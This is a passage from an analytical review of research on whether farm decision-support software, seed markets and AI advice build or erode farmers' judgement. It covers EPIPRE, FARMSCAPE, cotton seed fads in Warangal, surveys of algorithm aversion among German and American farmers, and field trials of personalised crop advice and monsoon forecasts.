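Daamen cites a 1982 study by K. J. Blokker, of the agricultural university in Wageningen, which found that about 40% of participating farmers left EPIPRE in 1980 and about 40% again in 1981. Most of them had learned enough about inspecting fields, recognising symptoms and the economics of spraying to decide without the system, so distrust doesn't explain the departures very well.

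Most participants departed from the recommendations in some way. They mainly sprayed earlier than advised, because the advice came by postcard and arrived late, and added maneb, a fungicide that Dutch farmers commonly mixed in. The organisers switched to the telephone after 1984. Before then, the number of overrides partly reflected postal delays, so it would have been a poor measure of farmers' distrust.

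Blokker's finding explains less about the later decline. Between 1980 and 1981 the number of fields in EPIPRE grew from 840 to 1,155, so new farmers more than replaced the ones who left. The lasting decline began only after 1983. Learning may have contributed, but so may money, because experienced farmers gained little financially from the system in the short term. Some farmers may also have moved to a version on videotex, an early online service, but nobody recorded its use.

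It is also hard to know how good the farmers' judgement was after they left EPIPRE. "I have learned enough" is the farmer's own assessment, and conditions changed. EPIPRE recommended no treatments against yellow rust in 1982, but 18 for every 100 fields in 1988. A farmer who left in 1981 would have had little recent practice with the disease when it came back.

Still, the rules were probably worth learning. In the same Danish Institute of Plant and Soil Science volume, Swiss researchers found that farmers using EPIPRE applied fungicide 35% less often than under the conventional method, with no difference in economic return. They also found the system highly valuable for training farmers.

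Farmers learned from the Dutch team as well as from the software. The team held meetings with them each winter, gave lessons in the fields during the season, visited many of the farms and discussed the results after harvest. A farmer who received the same recommendations on a phone, without this support, might have learned much less.

### Replacing a decision or helping with it

The Australian agricultural scientist R. L. McCown (2002) compared nine efforts to develop farm decision software, which had produced 14 products. He distinguished software that serves as a *proxy* for the farmer's decision from software that serves as a *tool* for making it. A proxy works through the whole problem and gives the farmer the best action, while a tool supplies something the farmer's own reasoning lacks, such as an estimate of how much water the soil holds, and leaves the rest to the farmer.

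Farmers used the tools more than the elaborate expert systems, some of which they ignored. McCown took this as a dramatic sign that family farmers resist having their decisions bypassed. A director of a large company can order staff to use a system, but nobody can give a family farmer that order. About 75% of Australian grain growers had a computer by the time of *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers*, but their use of decision software had not grown to match, so a lack of computers doesn't explain the low use.

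McCown's evidence comes from case histories, so it can't separate the effect of farmers' wish for control from the effect of other differences between the products. For example, a small tool that answers one question is usually also easier to learn and quicker to use. Higher use doesn't prove that the tools led to better decisions.

The categories can overlap. EPIPRE recommended an action, like a proxy, but it also showed the expected damage and the cost, which farmers could use in their own reasoning. A system may therefore be able to recommend actions without weakening farmers' judgement, as long as farmers can see how it reaches its recommendations.

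### From answers to "what if?"

McCown and his colleagues tried a different approach in FARMSCAPE, an Australian research programme for farmers who grow crops without irrigation. *Learning to bridge the gap between science-based decision support* (McCown, 2001) describes three ways for scientists to use models in farming. They can work out the best practice and recommend it, give farmers a tool, or join farmers in investigating what works on real farms. FARMSCAPE took the third approach. *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2009) explains that the team offered simulations of particular fields as a service, with no software for the farmer to run.

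A scientist ran the crop simulator during a discussion with farmers and their advisers. The team first entered the local soil conditions and weather records, then compared the simulated crops with those the farmers remembered from past seasons, so the farmers could catch mistakes before they relied on the model. The farmers could then ask what would happen if, for example, they planted sorghum with the water now in the soil. The simulator ran that choice through many years of past weather and produced a range of yields. The farmers discussed whether they believed the results and usually asked for another run.

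The scientists had expected farmers to want a forecast for each field in each season. Ingram (2022) reports in *The Cumulative Tradition of Decision Support Systems Research* that farmers instead treated the sessions more like a management game, working out rules for themselves. Once they had found a rule, they needed the service less.

*In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*, by McCown, Hochman and Carberry, reports that many participants in the project adopted the researchers' picture of soil as a leaky bucket of water. At first they bought or borrowed equipment to take soil cores and weigh the water in them, and later some invented shortcuts. In an interview ten years after the project, one farmer described finding 30 centimetres of moist soil while the neighbours were already fertilising and ploughing to prepare for planting. The farmer decided to wait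 for at least 60 to 70 centimetres before planting sorghum, and for more before planting cotton.

That is fairly good evidence that a person can keep using what they learned from a model after the model has gone. But it comes from one farmer, and the project started when farmers had good reasons to want help, because the seasons were unusually dry and growing cotton without irrigation was new to the area. One farmer told the team, "You need a doctor when you are sick", and at other times farmers may see no need for help.

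Other researchers have reported that farmers stop using software once they have "learnt the principles", a phrase Ingram quotes from a 2012 paper by Long and Parton. This explanation calls for some caution, because developers who have lost customers would naturally prefer to believe it. To check it, they would have to test former users' decisions, or at least question those users years later, as the FARMSCAPE team did.

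The approach is also expensive, since each discussion needed local data and someone who could run the simulator. The team spent its later years looking for a business that could provide the service at a reasonable cost.

### Hybrid corn and the loss of a breeding skill

The historian Deborah Fitzgerald argued in 1993 that hybrid corn had deskilled American farmers. Hybrids give high yields for one generation, but seed saved from the crop usually does worse, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. In her history of maize breeding, which Stone discusses, Fitzgerald described farmers who had developed their own local varieties and worked with public breeders. Within a few years of hybrids spreading, seed companies had taken over much of that work. In its 1936 catalogue, the seed company Funk Bros. warned customers that they "may not know which strain to order" and offered to choose the best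 one for their area.

A company catalogue is better evidence of what the company wanted its customers to believe than of what they knew. Other research suggests that corn growers were still judging seeds for themselves. Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of Iowa farmers found that the typical farmer first planted hybrids on only 30% of the farm's corn land. These farmers could compare the new crop with the old one before switching completely.

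Stone accepts that American farmers lost the skill of breeding corn, but doesn't count this as deskilling in his sense. They no longer needed the skill because they could buy consistent, easily recognised seed, and they could still choose between the products. By the same reasoning, a grower who forgets how to calculate a disease risk by hand may have lost nothing important, provided they can still tell when the calculated risk is wrong.

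### Cotton seed in Warangal

Stone developed his theory of deskilling from fieldwork in Warangal, a district in southern India where cotton growers could not easily judge products. He spent about 45 weeks there between 2000 and 2006. He interviewed 24 farmers in depth, surveyed 37 shops that sold seed, and surveyed households three times, starting in four villages and ending in nine. The household surveys recorded which seeds cotton growers had chosen, covering between 147 and 591 households each season.

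Those shops had sold 125 brands of cotton seed in three years. Of the 78 brands they sold in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003. Some packets contained the wrong seed, and companies sometimes sold identical seed under different names. Pest attacks and irrigation also varied so much within a village that even an honest comparison between two crops could mislead.

Villages took up seed brands suddenly and soon dropped them. In Gudeppad, a marketer gave one respected farmer a free box of a new brand, Chitra, and later brought other farmers to see the crop. It yielded about 15 quintals (1.5 tonnes) an acre, while three of the farmer's four other brands yielded about 14. The next year, Chitra was the village's most popular seed. Of the 25 growers who gave a main reason for choosing it, 16 named this farmer. None of the growers Stone interviewed could say what they had noticed in the field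 beyond a good yield. A year later, Chitra had almost disappeared from the village.

Soil and climate can't easily explain these fads. When Chitra was the favourite in Gudeppad, hardly anyone planted it in Oorugonda, a village three kilometres away with the same soils and access to the same shops. A good harvest wasn't enough to keep a brand popular. Ganesh had the highest average yield in Gudeppad in 2003, but its popularity fell sharply the next year.

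Farmers also did very little testing. In 2003, 59% of their seed choices were brands they had never planted before. When households tried new seed, 70% of them planted it on all their cotton land, so they had nothing to compare it with. Many knew little about the seed they had bought. In a survey of 520 growers, 45% said they did not know how much water their main seed needed. Of 280 growers who said they knew the size of the bolls (the pods that hold the cotton) on the most popular brand of 2005, only 44% were right.

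That brand contained a gene that makes the plant produce its own insecticide. It cost four times as much as ordinary seed and accounted for 45% of all choices in the 2005 survey. Monsanto, which developed the gene, attributed the spread of such seeds to farmers' own experiments. Stone considered it another fad, which this time had reached most of the villages at once. He did not blame genetic modification for the deskilling, because farmers had been following fads before these seeds arrived.

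Growers in Kalleda, another village, did have someone to advise them. Many bought from a trusted shopkeeper whose family had long had a paternal relationship with small farmers in the area. He made a high profit on a brand called Gemini, so he had little reason to look for problems with it, and he recommended it strongly. Gemini became the village favourite for a year, although the growers Stone interviewed knew almost nothing about its qualities.

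### Did the cotton growers lose a skill?

The journal that published Stone's study printed comments from other researchers. Pierre-Benoit Joly suggested that the brands might be so similar that farmers lost little by copying their neighbours. Stone answered that some brands were much more vulnerable to disease than others, and that mislabelled seed could cause a complete crop failure. Robert Tripp pointed out that many of these farmers had too little land to set any aside for experiments, and that a packet of the modified seed cost $38. He thought better public information and consumer protection would help them more than running their own trials.

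Ronald Herring made the more basic objection that Stone's argument depends on farmers having once been better at choosing seed, but Stone had no record of how they used to choose. Herring also thought that losing the old skills might be good for farmers, because Indian cotton yields had been very low in the past. Stone replied that the old yields, although lower, had been more predictable, and that farmers had known better what they were planting.

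Herring is right that the surveys lack a baseline. They are strong evidence that farmers were failing to learn about cotton seed, but they can't show that farmers used to learn more. Stone's best evidence that the market caused the problem comes from other places and crops. He reports that farmers in the same district relied more on observation when they chose rice seed, which was advertised much less.

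In Gujarat, in western India, farmers bred their own cotton with the same insecticide gene. Esha Shah, another of the commentators, found that they tested several local parent plants over three or four seasons before choosing one. Stone calls this *reskilling*. But Shah warned against assuming that everyone on the farm gained. Poorly paid girls aged about 10 to 14 did much of the delicate work of crossing the plants, while the farmers who understood the breeding did little of the manual work.

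### Maize seed in South Africa

Marshak, Wickson and colleagues (2021) studied small maize farms in South Africa through interviews and ethnographic fieldwork. According to a summary by the food-research platform TABLE, they argue that modern seeds, including hybrid and genetically modified ones, can cause "ecological deskilling". They divide this into the loss of practices, of knowledge about how living things are connected, and of the freedom to choose.

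Farmers used to control the stem borer, an insect pest, by putting ash or soil between the maize leaves. Pesticides and modified maize have replaced such methods. Farmers also used to sow when they heard the red-chested cuckoo, because the bird's migration follows the rains. Farmers who buy seed may instead sow when the seed arrives or when a tractor is available. When choosing a variety, many farmers have little information or money, or get advice from organisations with an interest in the sale.

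The researchers worry that farmers could lose whole crops if insects became resistant to the new methods and nobody remembered the old ones. Insects in South Africa have already developed resistance to modified crops. This is a good argument for preserving some older knowledge, but its strength depends on how well ash and herbs control a serious outbreak, which the researchers can't establish from interviews. The loss of choice is also a separate problem from the loss of skill. A farmer who knows which seed would be best but can't afford it needs money or credit, not more training.

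### Satellite maps, milking robots and new skills

Studies of digital tools in Sweden found that farmers learned more from the technology. For *Care in digital farming*, Lundström (2022) did fieldwork on how people used two technologies in their everyday work. Farmers and advisers used CropSAT, a system that uses satellite images to help farmers vary fertiliser within a field, and dairy farmers used automatic milking systems.

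Lundström found that farmers developed an "enhanced professional vision", meaning they learned to interpret the data and used it to find out more about a field or an individual cow. They also kept checking for themselves. A satellite image can show that part of a field is growing poorly, but a farmer may have to go there to find out why. Lundström concluded that dairy farmers need at least as much skill in reading animals as before, even though milking robots remove a daily routine in which a person handles every cow.

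That need doesn't guarantee that farmers will keep the skill. The farmers Lundström describes as supplementing the data with direct contact were experienced, so Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators applies here.

Her findings do support Glover and Sumberg's reply that new technology reskills farmers as well as deskilling them. They also separate the worry that farmers will pay attention to devices instead of plants and insects from the worry that control will pass to companies away from the farm. People often treat these as one. A farmer could become very good at reading satellite maps and still have less say over which products the supplier offers.

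The reply is convincing against anyone who treats every new technology as a pure loss, but it doesn't show that the new skills make up for the old ones. EPIPRE taught farmers to recognise rust on a leaf, a skill they could use without the system. Skill in reading a satellite map is less useful when the images stop or the map is wrong, unless the farmer has also learned something about the field itself. Whether reskilling protects a farmer's judgement therefore depends on which errors the new skills help the farmer catch.

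### Why wheat growers learned more than cotton growers

The histories of farm software and the fieldwork on seeds are easier to reconcile when we compare what farmers had to learn from.

| | Dutch wheat growers using EPIPRE | Cotton growers in Warangal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they examined | Diseases and insects on their own plants | Brand names and other farmers' crops |
| What changed | Disease levels, while the symptoms stayed the same | The products: 54 of the 78 brands on sale in 2005 had appeared since 2003 |
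| What explained the advice | Expected damage and the cost of spraying | Often only a dealer's word or a neighbour's example |
| Who helped them learn | Researchers, through meetings and field lessons | Almost no public advisers |
| What many then did | Left once they could decide for themselves | Planted a new brand on all their cotton land |

The comparison suggests that farmers learn when they can inspect what they are judging, when it stays the same long enough, and when somebody helps them interpret it. But it can't prove this, because the two groups differed in many other ways. Dutch farmers chose to join EPIPRE, and at most about a quarter of wheat growers did. Cotton growers in Warangal had to buy seed to keep growing cotton. Their seed market had also changed for reasons unrelated to any particular technology, including trade liberalisation, high cotton prices and government campaigns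 that had drawn farmers into the crop. Deception by seed sellers would have made learning difficult even with a much simpler product.

None of these studies tested AI advice, and AI tools differ from the older technologies in ways that could help or harm farmers' judgement. A vendor can update a model without telling anyone, and a farmer can't memorise the rules of a large machine-learning model the way Dutch growers could memorise a few thresholds. On the other hand, a chat service can answer a farmer's "what if?" questions at any hour, which FARMSCAPE could do only with a scientist in the room.

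A model's complexity may not be a major obstacle to farmers' judgement. Farmers in FARMSCAPE could not have reproduced the simulator's calculations, but they could check its results against seasons they remembered and keep asking questions until they found a rule they could use. An AI service that gave plausible answers without those local checks could leave a farmer just as confident in a rule that was wrong for the farm.

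## What farmers and advisers say they want

Dutch wheat growers used EPIPRE for at least a season before deciding whether they still needed it. Few farmers have that much experience with AI advice, so researchers ask what they would pay for, trust or insist on. Most answers favour keeping a person involved, but it is less clear why farmers want this or whether that person would catch errors.

### What a human adviser is worth to a German wheat grower

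Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024. They asked them to imagine buying advice on wheat fungicide from a human adviser or an AI tool, both of which would need the same data and take the same time. The farmers saw how often each source's advice had succeeded in the past (85%, 90% or 95% of the time). Success meant that following the advice exactly had given a better economic result than the farmer's previous management. Each farmer used a slider three times to choose how much to pay, with different success rates.

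The researchers then compared what farmers would pay for the two sources. If both succeed 90% of the time, a farmer who cares only about results should pay the same for either. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time and the human 85%, this farmer should pay more for the AI. A farmer who offers less for the AI when it does equally well or better is showing algorithm aversion. Unlike simply asking "Do you trust AI?", this comparison measures how strong the aversion is.

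*Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (2025), a later version of the paper, found that an equally good AI tool had to cost 21–56% less than the human adviser before most farmers would prefer it. If a farmer would pay €10 a hectare for the adviser's recommendation, the AI's would have to cost between €4.40 and €7.90. Most farmers also valued the two equally only if the AI outperformed the human by 11–30%.

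It is hard to take the 11–30% literally. The widest gap the farmers could see was 95% against 85%, which is 10 percentage points, or about 12%. Nearly all of the range lies beyond that, so it presumably comes from extending a fitted line. Some of the success rates it implies are impossible:

| Human adviser's success rate | AI's rate if 11% better | AI's rate if 30% better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 94.4% | 110.5% |
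| 90% | 99.9% | 117% |
| 95% | 105.5% | 123.5% |

If the researchers meant percentage points, the required rates would be even higher. A more sensible reading is that, for many farmers, no possible improvement on a good adviser's success rate would have made up for the lack of a human. The price figure is more reliable, because each of a farmer's three choices had a one-in-three chance of showing equal success rates.

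Both figures come from imaginary purchases. The farmers spent no money and had no crop at risk, as the researchers acknowledge. All the success rates were high, so the answers can't show whether farmers would recognise a poor tool or pay less for it.

A price gap of this size might not keep AI off farms. Supplying software to one more customer costs little, so a vendor could probably charge half as much as an agronomist. A bigger obstacle may be that farmers overall were willing to pay rather little for the AI tool, even those who weren't anxious about AI.

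The choice was also artificial, because farmers had to value the human and the AI as alternatives, when in practice the adviser may be using the AI. A farmer who pays extra for a human might then get the algorithm's recommendation anyway, and would get something for the extra money only if the adviser checks that recommendation.

### What crop advisers would give up

Maaz Gardezi, a sociologist at Virginia Tech, led a study of how advisers choose such tools. More than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America took part, according to the University of Vermont, whose researchers worked on the study. The advisers chose between imaginary tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they needed and who owned the data. This method, called a discrete-choice experiment, shows what people will give up when no option is best at everything.

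The advisers preferred tools that used satellite data and needed few manual entries over extremely accurate ones that needed a lot of data from the farm. Advisers who were optimistic about AI were more willing to supply the extra data. Cost and data ownership also mattered a great deal. The advisers strongly preferred tools that let users keep full or shared control of their data over those that gave a company exclusive ownership.

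The advisers also wanted to adjust tools to local conditions, edit the recommendations and verify them in the field. Gardezi concluded that they want systems that "augment rather than replace professional judgment". But the university doesn't list editing or field verification among the five features that varied between tools, so the advisers' choices probably can't show how much money or accuracy they would give up for either.

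Some of these wishes may conflict. Entering data by hand is a nuisance, but it is often why somebody goes to look at the crop, as it was with EPIPRE's leaf counts. An adviser whose software uses satellite images has more time to check the field but one less reason to visit it. If advisers get both less data entry and the right to edit recommendations, they may end up changing them for fields they haven't seen.

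Advisers have an interest here too, since a tool that needs their approval protects their jobs, though that doesn't make them wrong about its value. They don't seem especially frightened of AI. Joosse (2024) reports in *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* that 59.6% of the advisers Gardezi's team surveyed in August 2023 expected AI to affect their work in the next few years. Gardezi described about half as very optimistic about its effects on yields and the environment. Still, an adviser's right to edit differs from a farmer's, because if the adviser changes a nitrogen rate before passing it on, the farmer may never learn that the software recommended something else.

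Extension agents face a similar choice on behalf of much smaller farms. Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens (2019) ran a choice experiment with 320 agents in Nigeria, where the public extension service mainly gives farmers the same general recommendations despite large differences between their fields. The agents were willing to use tools that would tailor fertiliser advice to each site, but some cared more about accuracy and others about ease of use. An easy but less accurate tool saves the agent time on every visit, but any extra errors harm the farmers.

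*Factors influencing the adoption of AI-based technology in agriculture*, a University of Missouri thesis, reports on focus groups with farmers in the American Midwest about an app that uses AI to detect pests. The farmers' top priorities were ease of use, data ownership and higher net returns per acre.

### Three American surveys from 2026

The highest figure for AI use comes from MorganMyers, a marketing firm that represents agricultural companies, commodity groups and food companies. Its own account in CropLife, *AI Use in Agriculture Is Broad, But So Is Skepticism*, reports that 75% of farmers and ranchers had used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their operations. But only 24% fully or somewhat trusted AI's recommendations for their farm business, and 45% were uncomfortable letting AI influence real decisions, according to Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on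 AI use in the fields*.

The sample was small, with 166 producers and fewer than 40 agricultural retailers. Even if MorganMyers and its partner, the market researcher Ag Access, had chosen the producers at random, the 24% could be off by about 6 or 7 points. The two accounts also differ on regular use. MorganMyers wrote that nearly half of those who had tried the tools used them at least weekly, which would be a little over a third of all producers. Valley News Today puts the figure at 48% of all respondents.

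Bushel, a farm software company, got a much lower figure from a larger survey. Farming Portal's *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use* reports that 14% of farmers told Bushel they were using AI tools on their farm. AgWeb's *Farm Business In 2026* puts the number of respondents at 1,358.

The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. A farmer who once asked ChatGPT to draft a letter to a landlord would count towards MorganMyers' 75%, but might reasonably tell Bushel that the farm doesn't use AI. Among the larger farms in Bushel's survey that used AI, 50% used it for business or financial analysis and only 25% for predicting yields or agronomy. Neither headline figure measures how many farmers get spraying or fertiliser advice from AI.

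The word "AI" may affect how farmers answer surveys. Valley News Today describes a 2025 study by the pesticide and seed company Syngenta, in which most farmers said AI in agriculture felt "distant and alien" but found "digital farming" more familiar. *Farmer perspectives on digital agriculture in the US Midwest*, a survey with 247 responses, found that 93% of farmers used digital technology and 59% had used automatic steering guidance for more than ten years. Many farmers who distrust "AI" have probably relied on software for years.

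Some farmers ask AI for advice even though they don't trust it. In the MorganMyers survey, 40% said they used AI for crop planning or planting decisions, while 24% trusted its recommendations. Even if the 40% refers only to farmers who had tried the tools, that is 30% of the whole sample, still more than the 24%. Consulting a tool they don't trust is sensible if they treat its answers as ideas to check.

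MorganMyers also asked farmers what would increase their trust. Results from real farms came first, at 62%, compared with 30% for the ability to override the AI and 27% for transparent data sources. The ability to override is most useful to farmers who can tell when to use it, and a good record of the tool's results on local farms would help them judge that too.

The third survey suggests that farmers may reject advice for a reason that has little to do with trust. Purdue University's *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 400 American farmers, about 52% of whom saw no meaningful benefit in AI or data-driven tools. Asked whether the tools' recommendations would be difficult to follow, 63% answered "sometimes" and 22% "often".

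In *Farm AI adoption stalls as survey reveals 52% see no benefit*, Bueno (2026) reports that Michael Langemeier, who directs the survey, blamed "facts on the ground". A model may recommend planting corn on a certain day when the soil is too wet or the planter has broken down. A farmer who then plants three days later has overridden the recommendation without doubting it. This farmer needs a way to tell the tool about the broken planter and get a new plan. If the tool can't take that information, the farmer has to work out the next-best option alone, which is probably harder than following the original advice.

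### When checking the field counts as a problem

Adereti, Gardezi and colleagues surveyed 312 corn and soybean farmers in South Dakota for *Understanding farmers' engagement and barriers to machine learning-based intelligent agricultural decision support*. The farmers rated their agreement with statements about concerns over cost, knowledge, data security and confidence in the advice. One statement, quoted by Joosse, began "I still need to field check the recommendations".

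The researchers sorted the farmers into four groups by their answers. The largest group, 70% of them, worried about cost, security and their own knowledge, and somewhat less about the quality of the advice. Another 22% were very worried about all four. Another 6% were confident in their own knowledge but very worried about data security. The remaining 2%, about six people, had few worries.

The survey treats the need to check a field as a possible barrier to adoption. This makes sense to a seller, because a tool is worth less if the farmer still has to walk the field. But for anyone who wants farmers to keep their judgement, a farmer who agrees that the field needs checking is describing good practice. A developer who tried to remove this barrier could easily end up removing the check.

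Agreement with the statement is also ambiguous. One farmer may mean that the software is too poor to use without checking, and another that any recommendation should be checked against the crop. We can't tell from their answers how often either of them checks, or whether they would believe the software or what they saw in the field if the two conflicted.

### Is "aversion" the right word?

In their later paper, Massfeller and colleagues call algorithm aversion a "cognitive bias" that may hinder the adoption of promising technology. This implies that the farmers are making a mistake. Their preference fits the definition of algorithm aversion used here, but it could still be reasonable.

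Past experience gave these farmers reason to trust a human adviser more than an AI tool. Most reported good to excellent experiences with their human adviser over the previous five years, and most had had rather bad experiences with decision software that didn't use AI. The researchers told them that the AI tool had succeeded 90% of the time, but that is an average from other people's farms. A farmer could believe the figure and still expect the tool to do worse on their own farm, as the Oklahoma nitrogen algorithm did in Illinois.

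Suppose a farmer expects the human adviser to succeed 90% of the time and values advice by its average effect on profit. The table shows how low the farmer's expected success rate for the AI tool would have to be to justify the price gap at each end of the 21–56% range.

| What a failed recommendation costs | Expected AI success rate that explains a 21% discount | Expected AI success rate that explains a 56% discount |
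| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71% | 40% |
| As much as a success gains | 82% | 68% |
| Three times as much | 87% | 82% |

A missed fungal disease can cost a farmer far more than a well-timed spray gains. If failures cost nothing, only extreme pessimism would explain the larger discount. But if a failure costs three times what a success gains, a farmer who expects the tool to succeed 82% of the time instead of 90% should demand the full 56% discount. Modest doubts about how well the tool will work on one's own farm can therefore look like strong aversion.

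Farmers may also think that an AI's failures are worse than a human's, even if they happen equally often. The survey described how often advice had succeeded but not how bad the failures were. An unsure agronomist may recommend something cautious, while a faulty sensor could lead a tool to recommend no spray in a bad disease year.

Advisers also bear some responsibility when their advice is wrong. They rarely pay for the lost wheat, but they may lose a customer and have to come back and look at the damage, and the farmer can ask them what happened. Some vendors have begun to share the consequences too. Massfeller and colleagues mention that BASF combines its xarvio advice on wheat disease with compensation if a farmer follows a recommendation and it fails.

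If the price gap shrinks when the AI comes with compensation, at least part of the gap was about who bears the loss. *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers' risk assessment* (Massfeller, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would vary insurance against losses and what farmers learn about a recommendation's uncertainty, to find the combination that makes them most willing to follow the advice. As with nudges, that could also lead them to follow more wrong advice. If the insurance pays only when the farmer has followed the recommendation, a farmer who spots an error must give up the cover to act on it.

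The case for a real bias is stronger than these arguments suggest, though. In another part of the German survey, farmers rated how useful they expected an AI tool to be, said whether they intended to use one, and answered 16 questions about their anxiety towards AI. Among farmers who expected the same usefulness, the more anxious ones were less willing to use the tool. Doubts about its performance can't easily explain this, because the comparison already accounts for how useful each farmer expected it to be.

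But the evidence is also least certain here. The estimated effect of anxiety on intentions was −0.56 (90% credible interval −1.03 to 0.00), so the effect could be large or close to zero. The estimated effect on willingness to pay was much more precise, at −0.35 (−0.40 to −0.31). However, farmers' anxiety was inferred partly from the prices they chose, so those prices are not an independent test of anxiety's effect.

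Research outside farming also complicates the idea that people are generally averse to algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who think an algorithm is less able from people who simply dislike choosing one. In an online experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour human answers. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments with 841 people that examined choices about money and romance as a trade-off between keeping control and getting a better outcome. Neither study involved farming, but they suggest asking what farmers think they lose by using an algorithm before assuming they dislike algorithms in general.

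If farmers are wary of AI advice because it has no local track record, they need trials on nearby farms. If they want someone to share the loss when advice is wrong, a guarantee might help, but a better model won't help much. Their dislike of AI advice would be a bias only if it remained after both concerns were addressed, and the German survey can't distinguish such a bias from those concerns.

Maßfeller (2026), in *Farmers' Behavior and Policy Design in the Era of Smart Farming Technology*, recommends learning from other farmers as a remedy for aversion, which would supply part of the missing record. In a survey of 313 German sugar beet growers for the same dissertation, farmers were most likely to adopt a technology if they could see it used on many nearby fields and also talked to many of the farmers using it there. Most farmers in the fungicide survey thought their colleagues and farmer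 friends would not recommend an AI tool, so few of them would have heard good reports. But other farmers' enthusiasm is useful evidence only if one of them has made a fair comparison. Cotton growers in Warangal also watched and talked to their neighbours, yet they planted seeds they knew almost nothing about.

### Caution is not the same as catching errors

Two farmers could give identical survey answers about trust in AI, comfort with it and the importance of human judgement, yet differ in how well they choose which recommendations to override. Suppose both say they don't trust AI, and each overrides 10 of its next 100 recommendations. The system is right 90 times out of 100, and each decision has only two options. If the first farmer overrides exactly the 10 wrong recommendations, all 100 decisions are right. If the second overrides 10 at random, nine of those recommendations will, on average,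 have been right, which leaves 82 right decisions, compared with 90 from following the system every time.

People who distrust AI may still rely on it too much. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economics experiments since 2020 and finds that people may underuse helpful AI because it is opaque or threatens their autonomy, but may also rely too much on systems that work badly. A farmer can be suspicious of AI in general and still accept a particular recommendation when busy. Trials are needed to find out what people do with advice, because people answering a survey can only predict what they would do.

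Even the wish to edit recommendations is weak evidence that people will check them carefully. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes adjustable predictions as a way to reduce aversion to algorithms, because they give people a sense of control and perhaps of ownership over the final decision. That can make people more willing to accept a good tool, but it could also make them more willing to accept a bad one. For example, a grower who trims a fungicide dose by 5% may feel in control of the decision even though the crop didn't need spraying.

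People also do not reliably judge what they know. Many of the Warangal cotton growers who thought they knew the size of a popular brand's bolls were wrong, although they could have checked by looking at a plant. It is much harder to check whether a disease model was wrong last May, so farmers' confidence that they would notice its errors deserves even less weight.

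## Trials that measure what people do with advice

The German wheat growers who wanted a steep discount on AI advice were asked about hypothetical purchases. In field trials, farmers get real advice with their own crops at risk, and researchers can see how they use it. So far, these trials have produced much more evidence on whether advice changes farmers' behaviour than on whether farmers can tell good advice from bad.

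### Personalised advice in 257 villages

One of the main hopes for AI on small farms is that it could tailor advice to each farmer cheaply. In *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024) tested the underlying assumption that tailored advice works better than generic advice, using advice written by human agronomists, not AI. Their trial covered 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya, and they randomly chose about half of the villages to get personalised advice for three seasons.

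In those villages, farmers' households in India normally photographed their crops with a smartphone throughout the season, while in Kenya a trained "champion farmer" did this for the whole village. Every 14 days, an agronomist looked at the new photographs and sent a message, using pictures of neighbouring fields if a farmer had sent none. Farmers in the other villages got a standard message every 14 days, timed by their sowing date.

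Personalising the advice made almost no difference. On a six-question knowledge test, farmers in the generic villages averaged 4.3 points, and farmers in the personalised villages scored 0.004 points higher (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.06). This interval rules out all but a tiny average gain from offering the service. Yields didn't improve either. The farmers didn't notice the personalisation. In the generic villages, 44% thought the advice was tailored to their crop, and nearly the same share thought so in the personalised villages.

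The Indian half of the trial is a weak test of tailoring, because much of the "personalised" advice wasn't very personal. Of the 9,400 personalised messages to wheat growers, 6,322 contained no advice, usually because the crop looked healthy, and only 132 dealt with a specific problem in the photographs. In addition, only 10% to 27% of the invited Indian farmers enrolled, depending on the crop and season. The Kenyan half is a better test, since most invited maize growers enrolled and more than half of the personalised messages usually addressed a specific problem. It showed no gain in knowledge or yields either.

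Ceballos and colleagues suggest that engagement matters more than tailoring, because farmers who said they had received and read the messages knew more than similar farmers who hadn't. But farmers' memories of the messages were poor. In the generic villages in Kenya, the project's records show that it sent a message to 80% of farmers, but only 26% remembered getting one. In India, 75% said they had received a message, but the project had sent one to only 44%. Farmers who remember reading advice may also just be more interested in farming advice generally, so the difference in knowledge is weak evidence that more reading would help.

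Farmers with personalised advice visited their main plot about as often as the others, roughly 70 times a season, which is some evidence against the worry that farmers with a remote expert will stop walking their fields and lose skills. It is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a fortnightly message leaves much more for the farmer to work out than an app that answers questions every day.

The trial compared two kinds of advice, so it can't show whether advice by phone helps at all. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, an experiment with Indian rice farmers, suggests that it can help. Access to a digital service improved the farmers' knowledge and use of recommended practices. The benefits came mainly in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where the service raised harvests by up to 9% and cut severe crop loss by up to 21%. So even if advice has a small effect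 on average, it may matter a great deal in an occasional season.

### A monsoon forecast and what farmers already believed

Farmers in Telangana, in southern India, have to plan for the season before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages to get a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, get insurance, or serve as a control group. The forecast group contained 497 households in 100 villages, according to J-PAL, a research network for randomised trials. The forecast comes about 40 days before the rains, and back-testing over fifty years suggests that it is right about 73% of the time.

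The forecast changed what farmers expected, and they then changed the area they planted, their choice of crops, their spending on farm inputs and their businesses off the farm. Their response depended on what they had believed before. The same forecast can be good news for a farmer who feared a late monsoon and bad news for a neighbour who expected an early one. An earlier version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), reports that farmers cultivated more when the forecast was better than they had expected.

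This is how a sensible person should use imperfect advice. Suppose, to simplify, that the monsoon is either early or late, and that the forecast is right 73% of the time in both cases. A farmer who thought the two equally likely, and then gets a forecast of early rain, should now put the chance of early rain at 73%. A farmer who had put it at only 20% should raise it to about 40%:

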